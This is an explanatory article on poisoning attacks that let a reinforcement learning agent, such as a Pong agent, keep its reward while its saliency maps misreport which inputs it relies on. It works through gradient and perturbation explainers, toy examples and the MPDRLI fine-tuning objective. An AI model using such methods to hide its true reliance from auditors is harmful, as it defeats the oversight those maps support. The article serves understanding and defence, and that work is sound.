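# Attacks on reinforcement learning agents that preserve reward while corrupting their explanations

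## Reinforcement learning agents and the saliency maps that explain them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Modern agents usually choose their actions with a deep neural network, and nobody can tell from the network's weights why it made a particular choice. Researchers have therefore built explainers, which take an agent and one of its inputs and compute a saliency map. The map scores each input feature, often each pixel, by how much it mattered to the agent's decision. Engineers treat these maps as evidence about what an agent has learned, but someone who can alter an agent before its user receives it can change which features the map marks as important while leaving the agent's reward almost unchanged.

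In a hypothetical case, a company downloads a trained agent for Pong, an Atari game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth, from a public repository because training its own would take too much computing time. According to the documentation, the agent wins by about 20 points, and it does so in the company's test games. The documentation also includes saliency maps that highlight the ball, but when an engineer at the company recomputes them, they highlight a patch of background instead. *Malicious Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning Interpretations* (Huai, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes the same download route and reports an attack of this kind on Atari agents.

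### What an agent learns

At each time step t, the agent receives a state sₜ, picks an action aₜ and collects a reward rₜ, and the game moves to the next state. In Pong, the state is usually a short stack of recent screen frames, because a single frame does not show which way the ball is moving. The actions are up, down and stay. The reward is +1 when the opponent misses, −1 when the agent misses and 0 otherwise. The agent chooses actions according to its policy π, where π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s.

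Learning aims at a high return, the sum of the rewards in an episode (here one game), in which later rewards usually count for less:

Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) uses γ = 0.99, at which a point won 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point won immediately. People who compare finished agents mostly quote the undiscounted game score, which in Pong runs from −21 to 21. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) lists a Pong score of 14.6 for the human player and scores between 19.5 and 21 for five different learning agents. A Pong score near the maximum is therefore of little use to a buyer trying to identify which agent they have received.

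Explainers often use expected returns. Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the actions the policy might choose, so it measures how good the state is overall. The advantage of an action is the difference A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

A deep Q-network is a neural network that estimates Q. It takes a state and outputs one score per action, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. The network has no separate policy output, so the ranking of these scores determines the agent's policy. The network trains on stored experiences, each consisting of a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. For each experience, the training procedure uses an older, frozen copy of the network to compute a target equal to r plus γ times the highest score that any action gets in s′. It then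 adjusts the network's weights to shrink the squared gap between this target and the network's own Q(s, a).

In an actor-critic agent, the actor outputs a probability for each action and the critic outputs an estimate of V(s). In the Atari agents of Greydanus and colleagues, a single network ends in n + 1 units for a game with n actions. The first n units output raw action scores, or logits, which a softmax function turns into probabilities, and the last outputs the value estimate. Training uses the critic's estimate to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. After training, the actor alone picks the actions, so a saliency map of the critic's output can be accurate and still reveal nothing about why the agent moved the paddle up.

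### How explainers compute a map

In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) sort saliency methods for agents into gradient, perturbation, object and attention types. Attention maps typically come from a module that the designer builds into the agent. The other types work on a finished agent without changing it, so anyone who has downloaded an agent can use them.

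The simplest of them takes the gradient of an action's score with respect to the input. For a deep Q-network, Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, approximate the score near the current state s₀ by a linear function, Q(s, a) ≈ wᵀs + b, where

w = ∂Q(s, a)/∂s, evaluated at s = s₀.

Each entry of w corresponds to one pixel, and a large entry means that the score of action a is sensitive to tiny changes in that pixel. For an actor-critic agent, the explainer takes the same derivative of the actor's score for the action. The explainer feeds the network only the real frame, so it uses no off-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike those the agent receives in normal operation. However, Greydanus and colleagues point out that changing the frame along the gradient tends to make it less realistic.

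A saliency map based on the gradient of Q can also highlight pixels that affect how good the state looks but not which action the agent chooses. This is because Q is the sum of V and A, so its gradient is the sum of theirs, and V is the same for every action in a given state. Wang and colleagues' figures for the game Seaquest suggest how unequal the two terms can be. The average state value was about 15, while the average gap between the best and second-best actions was roughly 0.04.

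Wang and colleagues separate the two parts. Their dueling network is a deep Q-network with one branch for V and another for A, and they compute a map for each:

|∂V(s)/∂s| for the value, and |∂A(s, a)/∂s| for the advantage of the best action.

They call these derivatives Jacobians, the general name for the derivatives of one or several outputs. In the racing game Enduro, the value map highlighted the horizon, where new cars appear, and the score display. The advantage map showed little when the road ahead was clear but lit up when a car was immediately in front. *Robust Dual View Deep Agent* (2018) applies the same method to the value and policy outputs of an agent in shooting and item-gathering scenarios, so the method does not depend on the dueling design. Like the plain gradient, the method needs only real frames.

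Greydanus and colleagues found Jacobian maps hard to interpret and took a different route, which is to remove information from a small region and measure how much the output changes. Their perturbation method blurs the current frame I around a pixel (i, j):

Φ(I, i, j) = I ⊙ (1 − M) + B(I) ⊙ M

Here B(I) is a blurred copy of the frame, M is a soft round mask centred on (i, j) with values between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Far from (i, j) the frame stays as it was, and towards the centre the blurred copy takes over. The explainer runs the network on the original and on the altered frame I′, leaving all earlier frames alone, and gives the location the score

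S(i, j) = ½ ‖πᵤ(I) − πᵤ(I′)‖²,

where πᵤ is the vector of the actor's logits. For the critic it takes half the squared difference between the two value estimates. If the mask sits on the Pong ball, the blur makes the ball's position uncertain, and a jump in the logits gives that spot a high score. The procedure repeats this at every fifth pixel in each direction, which for an 80 × 80 frame comes to 256 altered frames per map.

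The altered frames that matter are all off-distribution inputs, since no game of Pong contains a half-blurred ball. Greydanus and colleagues chose a blur over a grey square because the square would add its own colour and edges, but blurring only lessens the problem. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) object that the network's function may not be well defined on such images. This is one of several doubts about saliency maps that arise even without an attacker. The method is nevertheless readily available. *Saliency Generation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a notebook for the open-source toolkit xaitk-saliency, shows users how to apply it to the game Breakout.

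Object saliency scores whole objects instead of pixels. Iyer and colleagues locate each object by template matching (sliding a small picture of it across the frame until it fits), paint it over in the background colour to get an edited state sₒ, and compute

w = Q(s, a) − Q(sₒ, a).

A positive w means that the object raises the expected return, as a pellet in Ms. Pac-Man should, and a negative w means that the object lowers it, as a ghost should. The explainer uses the Q-score of one action, so V and A mix here too. Whether the edited screen is off-distribution depends on which object is removed. In Pong, the ball is absent between points, but the opponent's paddle is always on screen.

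### What people use the maps for

Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025) write in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* that fields such as healthcare and autonomous driving need to understand their agents for trust, compliance and debugging. Saliency is one part of a large literature on explaining agents. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers.

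The most straightforward use of saliency maps is debugging. Greydanus and colleagues had Ms. Pac-Man agents that played badly, and the maps suggested that several of them tracked the corridors of the maze and ignored the ghosts. The researchers then reexamined the reward scheme and noticed that the agent received zero reward when a ghost caught it, so it was not directly penalized for being caught.

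The maps can also reveal when an agent scores well for the wrong reason. To test this, Greydanus and colleagues wrote an expert agent's most likely action into a few "hint pixels" at the top of each frame and trained new agents to imitate the expert. Control agents saw random values in those pixels. After three million frames of training, every agent scored at or above the human baseline, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play. The saliency maps showed a clear difference in all three games. The maps also helped non-experts. Of 31 students who compared two Breakout agents, 35.5% picked the control agent as more robust from video alone, and 58.1% did so after also seeing the maps.

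This experiment resembles the situation of the company with the downloaded Pong agent. The agents being compared have the same score and visible play, so they can be told apart only by their saliency maps. An attacker who controls the maps removes this way of distinguishing them.

Auditors have to approve an agent without having seen every situation it will face, and Iyer and colleagues list certification as one purpose of transparency. Research practice suggests that auditors may rely heavily on saliency maps. In a pool of 90 papers, Atrey and colleagues identified 46 claims about agents that cited saliency maps as evidence, and found additional or more direct experimental evidence for only three of them. Human readers are also a weak safeguard against misleading maps. Iyer and colleagues showed 40 participants short Ms. Pac-Man clips, each followed by object saliency maps, and asked whether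 the maps belonged to the clip. The participants were right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### The attack in two conditions

A saliency map that leaves out the ball does not prove tampering. When Greydanus and colleagues examined a strong Pong agent of their own as it positioned its paddle for a return, the map marked little besides that paddle, "not even the ball". They attributed this to the game's determinism, which made the ball and opponent so predictable that the agent needed hardly any information from the individual frame. Tampering shows only in comparison with the clean agent, the one that training would have produced without interference. The tampered agent is the one whose training or weights an attacker has altered.

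Write J for an agent's expected return, and I(s, a) for the map that a given explainer computes for action a in state s. The attack succeeds when both of these conditions hold:

1. The returns differ by at most a small amount ε: |J(clean) − J(tampered)| ≤ ε.
2. The maps differ by at least a large amount δ: the average distance between I(s, a) for the clean agent and I(s, a) for the tampered agent, over the same states and actions, is at least δ.

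The maps must be compared on the same states because two agents that each play their own games see different screens, and their maps would differ for that reason alone. The distance between two maps can be measured as 1 minus their top-k overlap, which Huai and colleagues use and which is the share of the k highest-scored features that the maps have in common. An 84 × 84 frame has 7,056 pixels, and two unrelated maps will on average share about a tenth of their top 706, so an overlap of 0.1 is no more than chance would produce.

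Neither threshold has a natural value. A sensible ε is no larger than the ordinary variation in score between batches of test games. A sensible δ is larger than the difference between the maps of two clean agents from separate training runs, because otherwise ordinary retraining would count as an attack. The definition also depends on the explainer, since the same tampered agent may meet the second condition for gradient maps but not for perturbation maps.

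Under changed reliance, the tampered agent bases its actions on different features than before, and the saliency map shows them. Under misreported reliance, the map highlights different features even though the agent still bases its actions on the original ones.

In Pong, an agent's reliance can shift between the ball and the opponent's paddle because the paddle follows the ball. In *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021), an agent was trained against a hand-coded opponent that tracked the ball at all times. Against a human, or an opponent that tracked the ball only as it approached, the agent did no better than random actions. The researchers suspect that it had used the opponent's paddle as an additional cue to the ball's position. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes a Pong agent that completely outplayed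 its usual opponent but could not return the ball once the experimenters hid that opponent. Its saliency map had marked the ball and both paddles, which a viewer could easily take as a sign that the agent was aiming past its opponent.

Nobody had tampered with these agents, but an attacker who strengthened the same habit might produce an agent that scores high and hardly uses the ball, so the ball is dark on its saliency map. The engineer who downloaded the agent cannot tell from the score and the map whether this has happened, or whether the agent still follows the ball and the map is wrong.

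## Why the same reward can come with a different saliency map

An agent's return depends on the actions it takes in the states it visits. A gradient saliency map depends on how sharply the network's outputs change with its input, and a perturbation map depends on the network's outputs for off-distribution inputs. These slopes and off-distribution outputs can change greatly with little effect on the agent's actions in the states it visits, so its return can stay almost the same while its saliency map changes completely.

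### What the return depends on

Suppose the clean agent follows policy π and the tampered agent follows policy π̃. The performance difference lemma, which *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) proves and credits to Kakade and Langford (2002), gives the gap between their expected returns:

J(π̃) − J(π) = E[A(s, a)] / (1 − γ)

Here A is the clean agent's advantage function. E is the average over the states s that the tampered agent visits and the actions a it takes there, with later visits weighted less.

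The proof follows the tampered agent step by step. At each step, the average of A(s, a) equals the average of r + γV(s′) − V(s), where V(s) is the clean agent's expected discounted return from state s. Multiplying the terms of step t by γᵗ and adding up all the steps cancels each γV(s′) against the −V(s) of the next step. This leaves the tampered agent's discounted rewards minus the clean agent's expected return from the same starting state.

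The lemma turns a limit on how differently two agents act into a limit on how differently they score. The total variation distance between two policies in a state is the amount of probability that one would have to move between actions to match the other. Let this distance be at most e in every state, and let no single reward exceed R in size. Returns then lie between −R/(1 − γ) and R/(1 − γ), so moving probability e from one action to another changes the expected return by at most 2eR/(1 − γ). The clean policy's own average advantage is zero in every state, so this is also the largest average advantage, positive or negative, that the tampered agent can have in any state. Dividing by 1 − γ, as the lemma requires, gives

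|J(clean) − J(tampered)| ≤ 2eR/(1 − γ)².

*Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations* (2023) states the same bound as a theorem. With e = 0.0001, R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the returns differ by at most 2, and the maximum return is 100.

The bound is a worst case, and at e = 0.01 it already reaches 200, the whole distance from −100 to 100, so it no longer limits the loss. Real losses are usually much smaller, because the bound assumes that all the moved probability goes to a disastrous action. If Wang and colleagues' average gap of 0.04 between the best two actions in Seaquest held in every state, an agent that moved 1% of its probability to the second-best action would lose 0.01 × 0.04 × 100 = 0.04, compared with an average state value of about 15. The gap varies between states, however. In Pong, a wrong move matters far more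 when the ball is about to reach the paddle.

The bound does not include input gradients or the agent's outputs for altered frames, and the lemma does not involve states that the tampered agent never reaches. A small change in action probabilities also cannot send the agent to very different screens. When γ = 0.99, an average distance of 0.0001 between the policies shifts at most about 1% of the discounted visits to other states, according to a result that *Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Rewards using Guidance from Offline Demonstration* (2022) takes from earlier work.

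If two networks gave the same action probabilities for every input, the gradients of those probabilities would also be the same. Two networks can therefore earn the same reward with different saliency maps only if the saliency method uses an output other than the probabilities, the probabilities differ only by tiny amounts, or they differ only on inputs the agent does not encounter.

### An agent with two features

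A simplified Pong agent with two inputs illustrates these conditions. The input x₁ is the height of the ball relative to the agent's paddle, and x₂ is the height of the opponent's paddle relative to the agent's. The agent scores its two actions, down and up, as −2x₁ and 2x₁, so it follows the ball and ignores the opponent.

Applying a softmax to the two scores gives a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−4x₁)) for moving up, which is 0.88 when x₁ = 0.5. The gradient of the "up" score with respect to (x₁, x₂) is (2, 0), and the gradient of the "up" probability at that point is (0.42, 0). Both gradients mark the ball as the only feature that matters.

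### Outputs that do not decide the action

Adding 10x₂ to both scores gives −2x₁ + 10x₂ and 2x₁ + 10x₂. The softmax depends only on the difference between the scores, which is still 4x₁, so every action probability stays the same in every state, and so does the return. The gradient of the probability of "up" also stays at (0.42, 0). But the gradient of the "up" score changes from (2, 0) to (2, 10), so a map of that score now marks the opponent's paddle as five times as important as the ball.

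*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) makes this point for image classifiers. Adding any function g of the input to every class score adds the gradient of g to each score's gradient, but leaves the softmax outputs and the training loss unchanged. Since g is arbitrary, the gradient of a single score can be made to look like anything. Many explainers use that gradient, and *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) describes computing maps from the scores before the softmax as the convention.

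Lerma and Lucas (2023) tried this on VGG19, a standard image classifier, in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*. They multiplied the last pooling layer's activity for the top-left corner of the image by 10 and added the result to every class score. They then used Grad-CAM, an explainer that applies gradients to a late layer of the network, to locate a soccer ball, a maze and a dog. In the altered network, the maps made from the scores highlighted the top-left corner whatever the picture showed, while those made from the softmax outputs did not change. The demonstration covers only a few pictures, but adding the same amount to every score always leaves the softmax outputs exactly the same. The change needed no retraining, and further training would not remove it, because the added term has no effect on the loss.

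The same change can alter perturbation maps if they are computed from logits, as in Greydanus and colleagues' blur method. Suppose the blur resets one feature of the two-feature agent from 0.5 to 0. For the clean agent, the method gives x₁ a saliency score of ½(1² + 1²) = 1 and x₂ a score of 0. Adding the shared term 10x₂ raises the score for x₂ to ½(5² + 5²) = 25. The opponent's paddle now gets a high saliency score because blurring it moves both logits by 5, even though this shift has no effect on the action.

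Adding the same function of the state to every action's score also doesn't change a deep Q-network's choices. But those scores are estimates of returns, and the added term would make them wrong. If training continued, minimizing the squared error would remove the term. Training doesn't correct a softmax actor in this way, because its action probabilities depend only on the differences between scores.

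Srinivas and Fleuret also ask why ordinary networks have orderly gradient maps if nothing forces them to. They hypothesize that a trained classifier's scores also reflect, as a by-product, how likely the image is among images of each class. To test this, they trained one image classifier to strengthen the by-product and another to weaken it. Strengthening it made the gradient maps better at identifying pixels that could be removed without hurting accuracy, and weakening it made them worse. The network with the weakened by-product still classified 74.9% of test images correctly, compared with 78.0% for the ordinary one. A gradient map's orderly appearance may therefore come from a part of the scores that plays no role in the decision.

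In an actor-critic agent, the critic's output is an even simpler target because it doesn't influence the actions after training ends. In the Atari network of Greydanus and colleagues, this output has its own incoming weights. Changing only those weights leaves every action probability unchanged, so e = 0, but can greatly change the map of the critic's output. If the new owner continues training, the critic's errors would affect what the actor learns. In a dueling network, the value branch contributes equally to every action's score, so altering it adds the same term to each score.

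### Small ripples with steep slopes

An explainer that uses the action probabilities avoids both of these problems. It can still fail if the probabilities change slightly over a very short distance, because the gradient can be large even when the total change is small. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate this with a sine wave. Adding ε sin(mx) to a function changes its value by at most ε but its slope by up to εm, so increasing m while ε stays fixed can make the slope arbitrarily steep.

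Adding 0.0004 sin(250,000x₂) to only the "up" score of the two-feature agent changes the probability of moving up by at most 0.0001, because with two actions a probability changes at most a quarter as much as the score. For e = 0.0001, the bound allowed a difference in return of at most 2. But the added term has a slope of 100 at its steepest points. At those points, the gradient of the "up" score is (2, 100), and the gradient of the probability, for x₁ = 0.5, is (0.42, 10.5). Both maps now mark the opponent's paddle as by far the more important feature.

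Pixels make this easier in principle because they typically take only 256 brightness levels. A ripple can cross zero at every level and still be steep there, leaving the output for every real frame unchanged. In practice, a network needs large weights to produce such a ripple, and a badly timed one would make the map flicker from frame to frame. Perturbation maps are hardly affected because they compare the outputs for two inputs some distance apart, and a low ripple changes neither output by much.

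### Features that vary together

The remaining possibility is that agents differ on inputs they do not meet. Suppose the opponent in training tracks the ball perfectly, so that x₂ always equals x₁. Consider all agents whose "up" score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and whose "down" score is the negative of that. In training, the "up" score is just (w₁ + w₂)x₁, so every pair of weights that adds up to 2 gives the same play and the same return. An agent with weights (2, 0) follows the ball, and one with weights (0, 2) follows the opponent. An agent with weights (−18, 20) appears from its gradient map to pay close attention to both. Training determines only the sum of the weights, which leaves open how the score changes when the two features move apart.

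Anders and colleagues give a general version of this argument. Images have many pixels, but realistic images can vary in far fewer ways. If the data lie on a smooth surface with d dimensions in a space of D dimensions, training fixes a classifier's slopes only along the surface. They prove that for any classifier and any desired gradient map, there is a second classifier that gives the same output on all the data and whose gradient map differs from the desired one by a mean squared error of at most d/D, once both maps are suitably scaled. Apart from the score display, four numbers determine a Pong frame: two coordinates for the ball and a height for each paddle. For a frame of 7,056 pixels, d/D would then be about 0.0006. This is only a rough guide, because objects in Pong move by whole pixels, so the frames don't form a smooth surface. The theorem also guarantees only that a suitable function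 exists, and an attacker still has to get a real network to compute it.

In their example, a bank scores loan applicants with weights of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income. The bank adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income. The expression 0.4 × income − taxes is therefore zero for every real applicant, so the bank can add 1,000 times that expression to the score without changing any decision. However, the gradient with respect to gender, income and taxes changes from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.9, 400.1, −1,000), so gender almost disappears from the explanation even though it still decides the outcome.

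Ordinary training produces such differences in agents too. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 networks to drive a simulated taxi by imitating the same expert, varying only the random starting weights. They then used model checking, which examines every state an agent can reach, to show that 82 of the networks behaved identically on a task of five jobs and so would earn the same return under any reward scheme. But when they ranked the ten input features by average gradient for these 82 networks, the rankings were not all the same.

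Among the 21 agents that Gross and colleagues list, the top feature is always the same and no feature moves by more than three places. Chance alone produced these modest changes in ranking, whereas an attacker would aim for large ones. When five agents that had been indistinguishable had to complete seven jobs instead of five, two never succeeded, one succeeded with probability 0.18, one with probability 0.94, and one every time. The experiment does not connect any particular ranking with failure, but it confirms that agents that behave identically in one task can differ in ways that matter in another.

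### Changed and misreported reliance

All the agents in the table play the two-feature game equally or almost equally well as long as x₂ = x₁. The gradients are measured at x₁ = x₂ = 0.5, except for the rippled agent, whose gradients are the largest the ripple can produce near that point.

| Agent | "Up" score | Gradient of the score | Gradient of the probability | Probability of "up" at (0.5, 0.5) | Probability of "up" at (0.5, −0.5) |
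|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2x₁ | (2, 0) | (0.42, 0) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Shared term added | 2x₁ + 10x₂ | (2, 10) | (0.42, 0) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Ripple added | 2x₁ + 0.0004 sin(250,000x₂) | (2, 100) | (0.42, 10.5) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Follows the opponent | 2x₂ | (0, 2) | (0, 0.42) | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Follows the opponent, shared term added | 2x₂ + 10x₁ | (10, 2) | (0, 0.42) | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The agent with the shared term is a case of misreported reliance, because it still follows the ball and only the map of its scores has changed. The agent that follows the opponent has changed its reliance. Both of its gradients have moved to x₂, which correctly shows the input it relies on. This agent usually moves the wrong way when the ball is above its paddle and the opponent's paddle is below it, as in the last column.

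Lerma and Lucas draw the same distinction when they compare their altered VGG19 with "Clever Hans" classifiers, which get the right answer for the wrong reason. If all the training photographs of horses carry a watermark, a classifier may learn to look for the watermark. A map that highlights the watermark then correctly describes a faulty classifier. In their own demonstration, the map is wrong even though the classifier works properly.

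An engineer who finds changed reliance has found a real change in the agent, and should expect it to fail when the usual relationship between the features no longer holds, as the Pong agents did when their opponent was changed or hidden. With misreported reliance, the agent plays as well as the clean one in all conditions, but the engineer may spend time repairing a fault that does not exist. The engineer also can no longer trust the map to show a real fault that appears later.

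The gradient of the probability distinguishes the two cases for the shared term, but not for the ripple, which also changes this gradient even though the agent's behaviour hardly depends on x₂. To be sure which case applies, an experimenter has to change one feature by a realistic amount while holding the other fixed.

The agent in the last row of the table is arguably the worst to receive. It follows the opponent, but the map of its score mainly marks the ball. This fits neither changed nor misreported reliance as defined here, because the agent has switched features and the map conceals the switch. The map can look so much like the clean agent's that the tampering does not meet the condition that the two maps differ. The bank's altered classifier serves a similar purpose by continuing to use an objectionable feature while drawing attention to acceptable ones.

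All of this assumes that there is a fact about which feature an agent relies on, but when features always vary together, that depends on what "relies on" means. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of explainers, distinguishes two ways to measure what a feature contributes. An interventional measure replaces the feature's value and leaves the others unchanged. A conditional measure considers only realistic inputs and captures what the known features reveal about the output. The two agree in general only if the features are independent. For the clean agent, which never uses x₂, an interventional measure gives x₁ all the credit. But when x₂ always equals x₁, knowing either feature reveals everything about the action, so a conditional measure that divides credit evenly would give half to each.

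Changed and misreported reliance are best understood in the interventional sense, in terms of what the agent would do if someone altered one feature alone. But such a change often creates an off-distribution input, so Atrey and colleagues' doubt about whether a network's function is well defined there applies again. In the bank's classifier, for example, the income and tax terms cancel for real applicants and gender decides the outcome, but for an imaginary applicant whose taxes do not match their income, the financial terms outweigh everything else and the map that seemed misleading is accurate.

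### Reshaping maps for a good purpose

Researchers have used this freedom to improve saliency maps. In *Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability*, Xing, Nagata and colleagues (2022) wanted maps that were both clear and fast to compute. In their simulated driving task, a new frame arrived every 0.05 seconds, but a perturbation map took 0.97 seconds. A gradient map took only 0.0021 seconds but was too noisy to be useful. They therefore trained a new agent to produce gradient maps resembling the old agent's perturbation maps.

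The new agent starts from random weights, and its training loss has two parts. One part penalizes the gradient saliency of every pixel that scores 0.1 or less, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the old agent's perturbation map. The other part protects the return by penalizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two agents' action probabilities. By a standard inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half this divergence, so guaranteeing e = 0.0001 would require a divergence of at most 0.00000002 in every state. Xing and colleagues' training only makes the average divergence small, so the return bound gives no guarantee here, and the evidence for unchanged performance comes from their measurements.

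Xing and colleagues tested the method on the driving task, on Breakout, and on a small grid world in which a red agent has to fetch a green object and avoid two distractors. The original agents fetched the right object every time and averaged 320 points in Breakout. The researchers plot the new agents' performance during training and describe the level they reach as similar to the originals'.

The maps changed far more. Across 10,000 grid-world states, the average gradient saliency on empty floor tiles fell from 278.10 to 0.00, while the saliency on the agent and its target rose from 56.04 to 72.52. Xing and colleagues also scored how well the maps separate important from unimportant pixels, and the score rose from 0.840 to 0.997, where 1 is perfect separation.

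The new agent does seem to be less sensitive to the background. The penalty uses gradients of the action probabilities, which do not change when the same term is added to every action's score, so adding such a term could not have lowered the penalty. The new agents in the grid world and the driving task were also much harder to mislead with small, deliberately chosen changes to their input, as expected if they respond less to irrelevant pixels. Training on action probabilities alone made agents only slightly harder to mislead, so most of the improvement came from the gradient penalty.

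The method works because training can shape a gradient map alongside the policy. The guiding maps do not have to come from the old agent. Xing and colleagues suggest that experts could draw them by hand, and an attacker could similarly supply maps that mark the background.

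## How fine-tuning can rewrite an agent's saliency map

Two years before Xing and colleagues published their method, Huai and colleagues used the same freedom for an attack called MPDRLI, short for "model poisoning attack against DRL (deep reinforcement learning) interpretations". Model poisoning means altering a trained model's weights before the user receives the model. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, had already changed the saliency maps of image classifiers in a similar way, but MPDRLI appears to be the first such attack on agents.

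### What the attacker needs

The attacker in MPDRLI has a trained agent but not the data it learned from. Huai and colleagues contrast this model poisoning with data poisoning, in which an attacker alters the observations, actions or rewards from which a model learns. They give no figures, but they consider model poisoning the more common threat because professional staff usually guard training databases, while an attacker can pose as a model provider.

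To replace the missing data, the attacker runs the agent in its game and records the states, actions and rewards. For each recorded state and action, the attacker computes the clean agent's saliency map and notes the k pixels with the highest scores. The attacker then fine-tunes the network, training it further from its existing weights, with a penalty on the saliency of those k pixels added to the loss. Finally, the attacker passes the altered agent on as if it were the original.

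Running the agent requires a copy of its environment, including the rewards. Anyone can download Atari games. Huai and colleagues also mention agents that advise on treating sepsis, and an outsider would find it much harder to collect substitute experience for those agents.

### The objective, term by term

Huai and colleagues state the attack for a deep Q-network. Write θ for the weights of the tampered agent and θ⁻ for the older, frozen copy that supplies training targets. Fine-tuning looks for the weights that minimize

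L(θ) = E[(r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ))²] + λ · 1/(T + 1) · Σₜ Σⱼ exp(Iⱼ(sₜ, aₜ; θ)).

The sum over t covers the T + 1 recorded states. The sum over j covers the k pixels ranked highest in the clean agent's map for that state, and Iⱼ is pixel j's score in the tampered agent's map. In the main experiments k is 706, a tenth of the pixels in an 84 × 84 frame.

The expectation at the front is the ordinary training loss of a deep Q-network. Inside it, the squared quantity is the Bellman error, the difference between the target and the estimate. Keeping this error small keeps the estimates accurate, which is meant to keep the agent playing well.

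The protection is indirect, though, because MPDRLI contains no term that compares the old and new agents' actions. Xing and colleagues, by contrast, penalized any difference between the two agents' action probabilities. If a score that was exactly right shifts by 0.05, its squared error rises by only 0.0025. But that shift could make the agent prefer the second-best action, since in Wang and colleagues' figures for Seaquest, the scores of the best two actions differed by only about 0.04 on average.

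The bound on lost return from the previous section does not help here. A deep Q-network always takes its highest-scoring action, so the total variation distance between two such agents in a given state is either 0 or 1, and a single changed action in any state makes e = 1. Huai and colleagues prove bounds of their own, which their introduction mentions right after MPDRLI, but these apply to a companion attack that leaves the weights alone and alters what the agent sees during play. The evidence that MPDRLI preserves the return therefore comes from their experiments.

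The double sum destroys the explanation by lowering the scores of the pixels that the clean agent's map marked as most important. The slope of exp(I) is exp(I) itself, so training pushes hardest on the pixels that still score highest. A pixel with a score of 2 contributes 7.4 to the penalty, one with a score of 0 contributes 1, and one with a score of −2 contributes 0.14.

The weight λ sets the balance between the two aims. At λ = 0, fine-tuning is ordinary further training. At a very large λ, it would lower the saliency scores even if the network's estimates of the return got much worse. Huai and colleagues use λ = 1, but the effect of that value depends on the number of pixels penalized and the units of the input. The penalty sums over the k pixels instead of averaging them, so raising k from 706 to 1,058, as they do in one experiment, increases the number of terms by about half. Slopes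 are 255 times as large when brightness runs from 0 to 1 as when it runs from 0 to 255.

By a rough calculation, λ = 1 can be a heavy weight. If the 706 scores start near 0 and training lowers each by 0.01, the penalty falls by about 7. At λ = 1, this drop would offset a Bellman error of about 2.6 at every step, in a game where winning a point earns a reward of 1.

Fine-tuning starts from the clean agent's weights. The clean agent already plays well, so its Bellman error is low and the first updates come mostly from the saliency penalty. Starting there also spares the attacker most of the training that the user downloaded an agent to avoid. Because no term in the objective ties the tampered agent's actions to the clean agent's, only the shared starting point favours similar behaviour in states that the recorded games do not cover. A skilled agent's own games are a narrow sample, with few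 of the awkward positions that a weaker player gets into.

Huai and colleagues briefly suggest a variant in which the map always highlights the same region, such as a corner or the border of the frame. They give no formula or results for it, though Heo and colleagues tested the same idea on classifiers. An engineer who looks at several maps might notice a highlight that never moves. The main version of MPDRLI specifies only which pixels should lose their highlights, not where the highlights should go.

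### Signed and absolute saliency

The points in this part and the next are analysis of the published objective, and Huai and colleagues do not discuss them.

Gradient saliency here is the plain derivative of the action's score (presumably Q, for a deep Q-network), which can be negative. A large negative derivative means that brightening the pixel sharply lowers the action's score, so the agent is just as sensitive to that pixel as to one with a large positive derivative. But the penalty uses the signed value, so it keeps falling as the derivative drops below zero. Fine-tuning can therefore reduce the penalty by making the network more sensitive to an important pixel, provided that the derivative is negative.

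Whether such a pixel leaves the top k depends on whether the explainer ranks pixels by signed or absolute value. A score of −8 puts a pixel at the bottom of a signed ranking, but by absolute value the same pixel may rank higher than it did before the attack. Huai and colleagues write of the "highest" saliency values, which taken literally means signed ranking. They measured low overlap between the clean and tampered maps, so most of the original pixels did leave the top k under whichever ranking they used.

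Signed ranking can also make the attack suppress the wrong feature. The two-feature Pong agent from the previous section scores "down" as −2x₁, where x₁ is the height of the ball, so the gradient of that score is (−2, 0). The ball's −2 ranks below the 0 for the opponent's paddle, which the agent ignores, so the attack would suppress the paddle instead of the ball for every "down" move.

Ranking by absolute value creates a different problem if the penalty still uses signed scores. The ranking would correctly select the ball for "down" moves, but the ball's score is already negative, so pushing it lower would increase its absolute value. Using absolute values in the penalty too would avoid this, because the penalty would then be smallest when the score is zero. Heo and colleagues do this in their classifier attack, and Huai and colleagues use absolute Jacobian maps for their companion attack.

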